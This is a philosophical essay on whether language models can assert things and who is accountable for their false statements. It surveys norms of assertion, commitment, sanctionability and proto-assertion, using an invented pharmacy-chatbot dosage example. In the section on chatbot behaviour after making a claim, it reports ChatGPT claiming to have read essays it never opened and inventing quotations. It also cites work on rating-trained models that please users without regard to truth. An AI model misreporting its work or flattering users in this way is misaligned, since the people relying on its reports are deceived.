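# Whether large language models can be held to normative standards, and who is accountable for what they say

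## What does it mean to hold a speaker to a norm?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. People ask chatbots about medicines, contracts and the news, and treat the replies much as they would treat a person's. They call them true or false, ask for reasons and complain about mistakes. In doing so they apply norms, standards that a statement can meet or fail, such as the rule that speakers should state only what they have good grounds for. Philosophers disagree about whether such norms can bind a model itself or only the people and organisations behind it. Courts and legislators face a practical version of this question when someone is harmed by relying on a model's false statement.

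Companies build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the program works through a huge body of text. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on conversational norms by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel of the University of Edinburgh and the AI company DeepMind, notes that this text ranges from Wikipedia articles to code repositories. At each point in the text, the program computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. In fine-tuning, people rate or rank the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Pretraining includes no check on whether a sentence is true, and raters mark down only the errors they notice.

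Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website that runs on a model rented from an AI company. A customer with a bad back asks how many 500-milligram paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. The chatbot replies, "Adults can take up to twelve tablets in 24 hours." The usual limit is eight. The customer takes twelve a day for three days and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

The AI company in this invented case is the *developer*, the organisation that trains the model. The pharmacy chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that offers a model to others or uses it in its own service (some writers say "operator"). The customer is the *user*, the person who prompts the model and reads, relies on or passes on its output. These roles can overlap, as when an AI company offers its own chatbot to the public and is both developer and deployer. A user can also become a speaker, since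 the customer makes a claim of her own if she tells her father that twelve tablets are safe.

One can respond to the wrong dose in three ways. The first is to judge the sentence against a standard and call it false, since the limit is eight. The second is to blame whoever said it. The third is to make somebody pay damages or put things right, for example by correcting the website. Only the first applies to a thermometer. If it reads 37 degrees when the patient has a fever of 39, the reading is wrong, but nobody blames the thermometer or seeks compensation from it. Any complaint goes to the manufacturer, or to the nurse who knew it was broken. All three responses could apply to a human pharmacist who gave the wrong dose. Much of the dispute about language models concerns which of these responses apply to them, and who should take the blame and provide the remedy if only the first does.

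### Assertion and its rival norms

The pharmacist's sentence would be an *assertion*, the speech act of claiming that something is so, as opposed to asking, guessing, quoting or telling a story. A speaker can say words without asserting them. Someone who says "If twelve tablets are safe, the leaflet is wrong" does not claim that twelve tablets are safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* traces this distinction between a proposition and what a speaker does with it to Gottlob Frege and Charles Sanders Peirce.

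When may one assert something? Most of the debate since the 1990s has followed a schema from the philosopher Timothy Williamson:

One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*.

Here *p* is the proposition and *C* is the property that philosophers try to fill in. There are four main candidates for this *norm of assertion*:

- The truth norm: assert *p* only if *p* is true.
- The belief norm: assert *p* only if you believe *p*.
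- The justification norm: assert *p* only if you have adequate justification for believing *p*. A stricter version, the justified-belief norm, adds that you must actually believe it.
- The knowledge norm, Williamson's own: assert *p* only if you know *p*.

A speaker who breaks the norm still makes an assertion. Lies, for example, are assertions, and on Williamson's view this is because the norm applies to liars whether or not they follow it.

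The candidate norms give different results in a simple case. You have had a cat for years, a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you answer, "I have a cat at home." Unknown to you, thieves have just stolen the cat. Your sentence is false, but you believe it and have excellent grounds for it. You did nothing wrong under the belief norm or the justification norm. Under the truth norm and the knowledge norm, you should not have said it, since nobody can know a falsehood. The truth norm also has a stranger consequence, which is that the proper answer was that you have no cat, even though saying so would have been a lie because you believed you had one.

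Two more cases further distinguish the candidate norms. A woman in a café reads the time from a clock that stopped days ago at 4.35, and by luck it is 4.35. Stella, a teacher, is a convinced creationist but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, and she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*.

| Norm | Stolen cat (false, believed, good grounds) | Stopped clock (true by luck, believed, good grounds) | Stella (true, not believed, good grounds) |
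|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | breaks it | meets it | meets it |
| Belief | meets it | meets it | breaks it |
| Justification | meets it | meets it | meets it |
| Justified belief | meets it | meets it | breaks it |
| Knowledge | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |

It seems to many philosophers that all three speakers said the right thing, which favours the version of the justification norm that does not require belief. That version also matters for any speaker whose beliefs are in doubt.

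Keith DeRose defends the knowledge norm by separating what a rule requires from what a person may reasonably think it requires. On his view, the cat owner broke the rule but deserves no blame, because she had every reason to think she was keeping it. Critics reply that if reasonable belief that one is following the rule is enough to excuse an assertion, the rule might as well be about reasonable belief. The case for the knowledge norm rests partly on how people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, and so does telling somebody flatly that her lottery ticket lost when your only evidence is the odds. People also commonly respond to a claim with "How do you know that?", which seems to presuppose that the speaker does know. This last argument is weak, because a speaker can usually meet the challenge by giving good reasons. "Are you sure?" is also just as normal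 a response, so the same reasoning would show that one may assert only what is certain.

Experiments on whether assertions must be true have produced conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, participants read about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection. Most said she should not tell a guest that she has one, which supports a norm that requires truth. Later researchers found two problems with the study. Maria knew that the inventory was sometimes mistaken, and "should" could refer either to what would serve her aims or to what she is permitted to do. When Reuter and Brössel changed the story and asked about permission, most participants gave the opposite answer. Markus Kneer also found that participants favoured a norm of justification over one of knowledge, and he found this again across cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes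 that the latest studies favour norms that do not require truth. This looks right on the evidence, but the entry is not independent of that research, because Neri Marsili co-wrote both the entry and the study that identified the ambiguity in "should".

How much justification a speaker needs probably depends on the stakes. Saying "There is no cheese in this curry" from a vague memory of the ingredients may be fine if the guest merely dislikes cheese, but reckless if the guest has a deadly allergy. Claims about dosage also need strong justification, because a mistake could seriously harm someone.

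### What a speaker owes afterwards

All these norms concern the moment before speaking, while another tradition deals with what comes after. Peirce compared assertion to signing a contract, one that leaves the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" if the claim is false and she has no good excuse. Robert Brandom developed the most elaborate version of this view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a *commitment*, which means she is open to challenge, and to criticism if the claim is false. She has an *entitlement*, the right to make the claim, when adequate grounds support it. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*.

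Suppose a human pharmacist makes the chatbot's mistake and tells a customer, "Adults can take up to twelve tablets in 24 hours." The customer counts her as committed to that claim and to what follows from it, for instance that six grams of paracetamol a day is safe. He also treats her as entitled to the claim by default, since pharmacists usually have grounds for what they say about doses. Her assertion in turn allows him to repeat the claim at home and, if his wife asks how he knows, to refer her to the pharmacist.

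Then he looks at the packet and says, "It says eight here." The two claims are incompatible, meaning that nobody committed to one can be entitled to the other, so her default entitlement is now in question. She can defend her claim with reasons, or pass the burden on by citing somebody else: "That's the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet." If the sheet really gives twelve, the manufacturer has to explain the discrepancy. If she checks, finds eight and says "I was wrong, it's eight," she cancels her commitment and the customer's licence to repeat the claim on her word. If she just shrugs, he will go on counting her as committed to a claim she isn't entitled to make, and he will trust her less next time.

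Each participant keeps their own score for everybody, and no score is official. The scores can differ, as when a second customer who missed the correction goes home still believing the original figure of twelve tablets. Anyone who takes part has *normative standing*, which means they can undertake commitments and others can hold them to those commitments. Michael Rescorla goes furthest in emphasizing what happens after an assertion. He argues that no norm governs making one, and that the only rules concern how a speaker must react to a challenge, by defending the claim or retracting it.

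In *The definition of assertion* (2024), Marsili distinguishes two burdens that this literature calls "commitment". *Accountability* is being open to criticism and other social sanctions if the claim turns out to be false. These sanctions are informal and mostly damage the speaker's reputation as somebody worth listening to. *Discursive responsibility* is the duty to respond when a listener legitimately challenges the truth of the claim. The speaker can show that the claim is true, defer to somebody else's word or take the claim back.

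Marsili argues that accountability does not include discursive responsibility, the duty to respond to challenges. A speaker with a reputation to lose has an incentive to defend what she says, but an incentive is not an obligation. He also gives cases in which each burden occurs without the other. At a dinner with colleagues, somebody says "I bet that they are in bed together" about two absent co-workers, though he knows they are absent for dull reasons. He can dismiss "How do you know?" by saying that it was only a guess, so he has no discursive responsibility, but the others may rightly criticise him once the facts come out. By contrast, a speaker in a competitive debate who argues that eating children is commendable has to answer every challenge, but nobody may blame her for the falsity of a thesis that everyone present knows she does not hold.

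Marsili's full definition of assertion has three conditions: the speaker utters an expression with the content *p*, presents *p* as true, and thereby takes on both kinds of commitment to *p*. He needs the second condition because of an objection from Peter Pagin. Someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" takes on both commitments without quite claiming that Socrates never existed. A pharmacy chain could likewise promise to stand behind whatever its chatbot outputs without itself asserting any of it.

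Withdrawing a claim affects the two burdens differently. The speaker no longer has to defend the claim, but the withdrawal doesn't help a customer who has already swallowed the tablets, and she can still fairly criticise the pharmacist for having said "twelve".

### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

*Accountability* usually has a broader sense than Marsili's definition gives it. In this sense, one party is accountable to another when it must explain its conduct to them and may face consequences. The conduct need not be speech, and the other party may be an employer, a regulator or the public. From here on, the word has this broader sense except in discussions of Marsili.

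Accountability differs from moral responsibility and from liability. Someone is *morally responsible* if she is a fitting target of praise or blame, and most accounts require that she had some control over what she did and knew, or could have known, what she was doing. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Suppose the pharmacist read "twelve" off a data sheet with a misprint that no reasonable person would have spotted. It is hard to blame her, but her employer and her regulator may still demand an explanation. If she was instead careless, she deserves some blame, and in many legal systems her employer would have to pay the customer even though nobody at head office did anything wrong. Because the party who pays need not be at fault, a court can order a company to pay for a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot asserted anything.

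Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that existing conversational agents are not moral agents in the sense that would make them morally responsible for what they say. They give little argument for this and stay neutral on whether such systems could have minds. Yet they also classify an AI assistant's "It's raining" as an assertive, which they define as an utterance that commits the speaker to things being as described. They do not explain what an assistant's commitment amounts to if nobody can hold the assistant responsible. Whether a model can make an assertion at all depends largely on what that commitment is.

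### Different conversations, different norms

Their main argument is about which norms apply. Truth is the right test for "It's raining" but a poor one for other things a chatbot might say. "Seek out therapy immediately" is advice, and its quality depends on whether it suits the listener's ends and whether those ends are worth having. A promise succeeds if the speaker keeps it, which is a problem for a system that doesn't remember making it. The pharmacy chatbot's answer is a claim about a safe limit, but a customer with a sore back will also hear it as advice.

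The purpose of the conversation matters as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare three domains:

- Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so its norms include fit with the evidence, consistency, and keeping facts apart from opinions. Even here the standard moves: a journal article needs support for nearly every claim, while two researchers swapping ideas may trade in hunches.
- Democratic debate aims at cooperation between people who disagree. Its central virtue is civility, along with honesty about one's own views and a willingness to justify them. People also speak there about their needs and identities, and sincerity matters to such claims as well as accuracy.
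- Storytelling aims at originality and aesthetic value, and truth may hardly matter. A chatbot playing a poisoner in a detective story can give a wrong dose without any fault.

They admit that real conversations mix these domains, as political satire does, and that the intended audience and the role of the technology change what is appropriate. They also warn that people could pretend to be doing creative work to get around norms of truthfulness. This is harder to police in a general-purpose chatbot, because novelists and patients type into the same text box. The pharmacy's customer, however, typed her question on a website bearing the pharmacy's name, so she had good reason to take the reply as information about a medicine.

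## Can a language model make an assertion?

A human pharmacist who told the customer the wrong dose would have made an assertion. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) ask whether a chatbot that produces the same sentence has also made one. They use the name *thesis of chatbot assertion* for the claim that chatbots built on language models are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of what current ones produce is assertion. They do not accept the thesis as it stands, but they think that anyone who rejects it should explain why it looks so plausible.

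### Why chatbots look like speakers

Chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Pretraining alone may give a model's outputs only the function of being likely continuations of a text, but the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that fine-tuning can give them the function of describing the world, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots only because the answers are right often enough. This fits the many theories according to which assertion aims at truth.

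Butlin and Viebahn's argument from function is stronger for some models than for others, because it depends on what fine-tuning rewards. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. The paper argues that training on human ratings makes a model polite to the user, who wanted an answer, but indifferent to whether the answer is true. False answers alone don't refute Butlin and Viebahn, since a thing can have a function and often fail at it, as diseased hearts do. But a developer who checks answers against known facts selects for truth, while one who relies mostly on users' approval selects partly for pleasantness.

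Chatbots also appear to switch between stating facts, asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting people and telling stories. Researchers who complain that a model "hallucinates", meaning that it presents a falsehood as fact, assume that it presents only some of its sentences as fact. They don't make this complaint about a villain's lies in a story that the user asked for.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models register this difference. They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true but sounds absurd when someone asserts it. The researchers told twelve models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and asked whether this made sense. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud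 from a school worksheet and added her own comment. The share of "yes" answers was higher in the worksheet version, by 40 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 53 when they reasoned first. For an ordinary sentence, the same change added only 15 and 6 points. The models evidently distinguished asserting from reciting, but they were judging Robin's speech, and a system could classify other people's speech acts correctly without performing any itself.

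Finally, chatbots behave as asserters should after making a claim. They defend it, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it in the next sentence and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong. Williams and Bayne point out that no clock or recorded message does anything like this. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) discusses a case that shows how little such behaviour can prove. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces that it had not opened. When she asked whether it was reading them, it insisted that it was and cited lines that she had never written. When pressed further, it admitted that it had failed to retrieve one essay but still falsely implied that it had read others. ChatGPT defended, explained and retracted its claims, but none of this depended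 on what it had done. Most objections to the thesis concern what underlies such behaviour.

### Does a chatbot understand its own sentences?

The *understanding objection* has a simple form:

1. A speaker can assert a sentence only if the speaker understands it.
2. Chatbots do not understand the sentences they produce.
3. So chatbots do not assert anything.

Most of the dispute is about whether chatbots understand. Sceptics argue that a system trained only on text could learn how the word "red" combines with other words without knowing what red is. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people have a partial grasp of "red", and understanding concepts such as addition or gene depends more on drawing the right inferences than on the senses. They cite studies from 2021 to 2024 that found that models trained only on text had internal patterns matching real structures,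 including relations between colours and between places. Leading chatbots now also process images and sound, so the objection about text-only training applies to fewer and fewer of them.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute between those who see human-like abilities in models and those who see shallow pattern matching to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are. If that is right, better test scores won't end the dispute. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats it as unresolved. But showing that models lack full understanding isn't enough to support the objection. Someone with only a vague notion of metabolism can still assert that the liver metabolises paracetamol. A chatbot that can work out that twelve 500-milligram tablets make six grams, and that this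 exceeds the usual limit, grasps the sentence about the dose at least as well as many people who might repeat it.

### Beliefs and intentions

Understanding a sentence is not enough to assert it. One can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" with full understanding and only be testing a microphone. The *attitudes objection* adds what seems to be missing:

1. An asserter must be capable of believing or disbelieving what it says, and of intending to say it.
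2. Chatbots can have neither beliefs nor intentions.
3. So chatbots do not assert anything.

The requirement for assertion is a capacity for belief, not belief in what is said, since liars assert things they do not believe. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not reflect one's beliefs. Intention is needed too. Ants that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would not be saying anything, because they would not intend to. Few critics dispute the requirement. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne question the flat denial that chatbots have beliefs and intentions, because belief may come in degrees. Philosophers already argue about whether animals, small children and people with delusions fully believe things.

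Evidence on whether language models have beliefs comes largely from *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a model's internal activity. By 2023 several teams had found patterns of activity that differed between true and false statements, although critics doubted that these resembled beliefs. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that such a pattern could affect output. When they shifted the internal activity of two Llama models along the direction that tracked truth, the models began to treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

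Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models' own answers rather than statements supplied by researchers, as in those experiments. They collected wrong answers that the same model could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, yet answer correctly when asked where she was born. They then let each model continue and counted how often it took back its wrong answer unprompted. The highest rate was about a quarter of cases, for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions. Olmo 2 7B did so in only 1.5% of cases on another set.

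A probe trained on unrelated trivia was poor at identifying correct answers, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. To test whether the state it detected had any effect, Yang and Jia took the average internal activity after correct trivia answers and subtracted the average after incorrect ones. They then added or subtracted this difference at the last word fragment of a new answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and adding it reduced the rate nearly to zero.

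These results support the thesis more than the earlier ones, because they connect an internal state to whether a model stands by its claim. They also show how unstable this "belief" can be. While producing the name Clinton, the model was in the state that goes with a correct answer, though it rejected the same answer when asked in another form. People sometimes blurt out what they know to be false, but we expect their beliefs to stay fairly steady from one question to the next. Yang and Jia selected cases of conflict, so their study cannot show how often such conflicts occur. They also tested small models, mainly with seven or eight billion parameters, and left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and often correct themselves.

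Evidence about intentions is weaker. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues identified internal states that represented tasks, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital, and could start or stop a task by changing them. Williams and Bayne think these states play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. But a state that triggers translation falls well short of an intention to tell somebody something. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions of that kind. Training scores texts, so nothing ensures that a model will consistently prefer to convey one proposition over another. Forming an intention also normally means ruling out other options, and a model trained to maximise a score may have no such commitment. Their argument is not decisive, because a model need not have the aim it was trained towards. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet people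 intend many other things. Still, anyone who attributes intentions to a model needs evidence about the trained model itself, and there is little so far.

### Tracking other minds

According to Paul Grice's theory of communication, first published in 1957, a speaker must intend her listener to form a belief, to recognise that she intends this, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. Other theories require speakers to keep track of the *common ground*, roughly what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. Both require *mentalizing*, the ability to represent what others think. According to the *mentalizing objection*, chatbots do not make assertions because assertion requires this ability and they lack it, or at least do not use it when they produce text.

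Critics dispute the requirement as well as the claim about chatbots. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects to treating Grice's intentions as a requirement for using language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without them, and an official who pronounces a couple married relies on an office, not on nested intentions. Neither is asserting anything, so these examples leave open whether assertion needs such intentions. Williams and Bayne reply more directly that adults in ordinary conversation often use cruder shortcuts, so a requirement strict enough to exclude chatbots could also exclude much human talk.

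Some early studies credited models with this ability, but later ones, up to 2024, found that trivial changes to a story could make the models fail. Zheng and colleagues then compared each model's answers on two tasks. In one, the model rated how likely a speaker named Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of twelve situations, such as reading aloud, misspeaking, or having evidence that she does not believe. In the other, it was given a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. Someone who interprets speech by thinking about speakers should suggest only situations in which they would expect a speaker to say those words.

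The two sets of ratings agreed in four of the 24 combinations of model and setting. When the models reasoned first, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own ratings of Robin had ruled out for Moore's sentence, depending on the model family. Many mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning, which suggests that they recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out the answer from Robin's point of view. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes, and that larger commercial models may do better.

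The ratings also fit the belief norm better than the justification norm. When Robin's evidence showed that a glass skywalk was safe but she did not believe it, nearly all the models rated her as likely to deny that it was safe. She is in the same position as Stella, the creationist teacher, who many philosophers think was right to follow the evidence. But the models were rating how *likely* Robin was to say each sentence, so their answers may reflect predictions about how stubborn people talk rather than a rule they would apply to anyone, including themselves.

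### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, rejects the thesis but tries to explain its appeal. He holds that chatbot outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a *prop* is an object that prescribes what players should imagine. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. On this view, a chatbot's text is a prop that prescribes that users imagine a character who has spoken.

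Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, although she had watched him build it. Weizenbaum thought such programs could cause delusion in normal people. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and wanted privacy while she wrote about personal matters.

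Make-believe can convey real information. Somebody who is told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory thinks that we similarly pretend a pocket calculator answers questions, and that we gain knowledge from it because its workings reliably match arithmetic. A customer could likewise imagine that somebody at the pharmacy's website is talking to her and sincerely believe the dose, even when a wrong dose could damage her liver.

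The premise that the outputs are meaningless is harder to defend. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. He didn't intend to tell her anything, yet she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. The case shows that a sentence's public meaning can differ from anything the speaker meant by it, though it doesn't prove that meaning requires no intention, since the doctor did mean something by the words. Stone and Stojnić argue that the conventions of language are enough to give chatbot sentences a public meaning. If so, a fictionalist can still say that the assertion is imaginary, but the sentence about twelve tablets has its ordinary English meaning and is really false.

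Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory sees no deep difference between chatbots and calculators. Yang and Jia found an internal state in language models that governs whether they stand by an answer, and a calculator has no such state. Mallory could accept this result, because he separates what a network represents from what its text means. He has more trouble with the users who, as he admits, really believe they are talking to somebody. A customer who is pretending and one who is not are doing different things with the same reply, but that is a difference between the customers. It would be odd if whether the chatbot had asserted anything depended on which of them was reading.

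### Changing the concept

The concept of assertion may be the problem. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) sort theories of assertion by whether they define it through its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. They predict that all of these theories will prove too closely modelled on human beings, and suggest that philosophers can find a notion of assertion that fits machines by stripping out the merely human features. They propose looking for the account on which assertion would give audiences the most knowledge, and for this reason they find the knowledge norm tempting. They do not carry out the project, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a genuine category.

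The prediction still has no theory to support it. Williams and Bayne think its chances are poor, because someone would have to produce the revised account of assertion and then show that it is better than the existing ones. A revised account could also easily drop too many of the requirements for assertion. For example, if an assertion is just an output that reliably gives people true information, a railway departure board makes assertions. Requiring that an assertion also be open to challenge and defence would raise the questions about understanding and belief again.

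Cappelen and Dever (2025) later make the much stronger claim, in *Going Whole Hog*, that sophisticated models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They object to starting from low-level facts about computation, a mistake they call the "Just an X" fallacy. This is a fair warning against inferring from how training works that a model cannot have intentions. But the failure of that inference does not show that models have intentions, and the states that Yang and Jia found fall well short of full-blown belief.

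### Do models cooperate?

A very different case against the thesis comes from moral philosophy. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge in the way people do when conversation goes well, by giving their word in a joint inquiry. His argument runs:

1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*: a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation, and to act accordingly.
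2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as the best human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

The most contentious step is the claim that models lack discursive respect. Almotahari argues that in a joint activity, anyone who receives this kind of respect owes it in return, or else is mooching off a partner who does their share. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. He concludes that the chatbot had no such respect for you. Renaming the attitude "quasi-respect" would not avoid the argument, because anything that played the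 same part in conversation would create the same obligation.

Most people will agree about the browser tab, but the conclusion is less secure because respect does not always create a debt. Almotahari allows that an adult may show respect to a very young child who owes none in return, because their abilities differ. He also suggests that we owe models nothing because they cannot suffer the harm that disrespect does to people, such as being made to feel small. But a system might keep track of what its user wants to know, and answer accordingly, without being able to suffer in this way. It would then meet his definition of discursive respect and still fail his test.

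Toddlers seem to assert things, though they are hardly cooperative in Grice's sense. Almotahari replies that they assert only in the everyday sense of the word, much as people call tomatoes vegetables, and that they pass on knowledge in some other way. He suggests that models may pass on knowledge through reliable signals, as macaques do. So a chatbot could still be a dependable source, and even an asserter in the everyday sense. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that believing a chatbot differs from taking a person's word.

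Almotahari also uses it to raise a new doubt about understanding. Someone who could sort the final positions of chess games into wins and non-wins, but did not know that players try to win, would not understand winning. Similarly, understanding what it is for a sentence to be true may include knowing how truth should guide what one tells others. He presents this as a challenge to defenders of models and does not claim to prove that they can't meet it.

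### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which have some features of full assertion but lack others or have them only to a limited degree. A toddler does the same when she answers "zoo!" to someone who asks what she did today. She has some idea of what a zoo is and some sense that words can be wrong, though she may call a rhinoceros a dinosaur and has only a shaky grasp of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne argue that the usual objections to chatbot assertion show that chatbots' understanding, belief and mentalizing are incomplete rather than absent.

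Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that a speech act can be partial, since it doesn't seem possible to half promise or half assert something. One reply draws on Marsili's cases. If a speaker can be open to criticism for a falsehood without having to answer challenges, or have to answer challenges without being open to that criticism, then a speaker can do part of what an asserter does.

The comparison with toddlers has limits, some of which Williams and Bayne acknowledge. They think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion than chatbots are. A toddler falls short because she can't defend what she says, though she plainly has wants and experiences. A chatbot can give a page of reasons on request, but whether it has wants or experiences is in doubt. Correcting a toddler also helps her learn to be a speaker, whereas a customer's correction of a chatbot usually does nothing for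 the next customer unless the developer retrains the model.

For anyone relying on the answer, the more important difference is that a toddler's speech is recognizably a toddler's. Her parents know where she went that day and can fill in what "zoo!" leaves out. The pharmacy's customer gets a complete, confident sentence from the model, with no sign of which features of assertion are missing. Proto-assertion fits the mixed evidence better than a flat yes or no, but the label covers very different systems. It could apply both to a system with steady belief-like states and to one that only produces fluent excuses.

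### What the answer would settle

If the thesis is true and the pharmacy's chatbot did assert that twelve tablets are safe, the assertion would break the truth norm and the knowledge norm, and one could criticise the chatbot for making it as well as the sentence for being false. The chatbot might still be unable to make amends. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a system able to assert might lack the agency and social standing that an apology requires. The chatbot's assertion also would not excuse the company, just as a human pharmacist's assertion does not excuse her employer.

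Suppose the thesis is wrong. The customer is still in hospital, and if Stone and Stojnić are right about meaning, the chatbot's sentence is still false. The pharmacy chain may have made the claim itself through the chatbot, which would be a case of *proxy assertion*, or it may be liable on grounds unrelated to assertion.

Whether a language model can make assertions could affect whether it ever makes sense to direct blame at the model, but the ability to assert may not be enough. Leighton distinguishes responsiveness to norms, such as adjusting a claim after a correction, from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. Leighton thinks current models have only responsiveness. Butlin and Viebahn would not count a system as making assertions at all unless losing credibility was bad for it.

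## Must a speaker be open to sanction, or have a place in a social practice?

Assertion is a social practice with norms. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that these norms apply to a speaker only if others can penalise it for breaking them, and that a speaker who can't be sanctioned can't make assertions. A pharmacist who keeps giving wrong doses, for example, loses her customers' trust and eventually her job. Rival accounts ask instead whether the speaker belongs to a practice in which people challenge one another and answer for what they say. If a chatbot falls short only because it has nothing to lose, a different kind of model might qualify, but no improvement to the model will be enough if it lacks a place that only a community can give.

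### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the speaker must have *sanctionability*, meaning that it is open to penalties that are bad for it. Williams and Bayne explain that sanctionability has three parts:

- Tracking: the people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
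- Sensitivity: the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Stake: losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Suppose the pharmacy had used a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Given the customer's question about paracetamol, it might continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Butlin and Viebahn think such a model fails before sanctions come up, because its outputs have no descriptive function. People could still track how often it was right, but listeners' opinions of its credibility play no part in pretraining, and nothing suggests that it has a stake in how credible they find it.

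A fine-tuned model meets more of the conditions. It may have a descriptive function if its developer trained it for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means sticking to the evidence it has. Users can track its accuracy and consistency. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that it might have sensitivity, because human raters' judgements of its credibility shaped how it answers. They think it fails only the stake condition.

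Its sensitivity to judgement is also doubtful, because the people who shaped the model's behaviour are mostly not the people who rely on it. The raters did their work before the pharmacy's customer typed her question, and her own complaint usually has no lasting effect on the model.

To show why stake is necessary, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility, and it responds when they do. Yet it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts that the patient has a fever, or that pressing the button punishes it.

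The thermometer example shows that tracking and sensitivity are not enough, but it does not show that stake is what is missing, because a thermometer lacks much else. It does not know what a fever is and cannot give a reason for its reading. If every press of the button also caused it pain, it would have something to lose, but "39 degrees" would still not seem to be its claim. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, since they say only that stake is necessary. A better argument for their view is that a sanction must make a difference to the one sanctioned. A loss of credibility that does not matter to a speaker does not penalize it, just as a fine that somebody else pays does not penalize the offender. This leaves open why assertion should need penalties at all, when a speaker who reliably corrected its mistakes might give listeners most of what they want.

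### What would count as an interest?

Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, though they do not offer a theory of interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

What a chatbot says about itself is poor evidence of whether anything matters to it. *Beyond Bullshit* quotes a chatbot's apology containing the sentence "Your trust is important to me." Customer-service staff routinely write this, so a model trained on their messages would produce it whether or not anything mattered to it. Conduct that the sentence alone does not explain would be better evidence, for instance if a model gave up other goals to keep its users' trust, across many situations and without being prompted.

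Companies complicate the requirement. If the pharmacy chain writes on its website that it sells only licensed medicines, most people would say the company has claimed this. A company is not conscious, but it has a stake, because it loses sales when people stop believing it. If that is enough, a model that persistently acted to protect its reputation might have a stake without being conscious. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the company's losses are really losses to its owners and staff. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, the stake in what the chatbot says belongs to the company, because the company suffers when customers stop trusting the chatbot.

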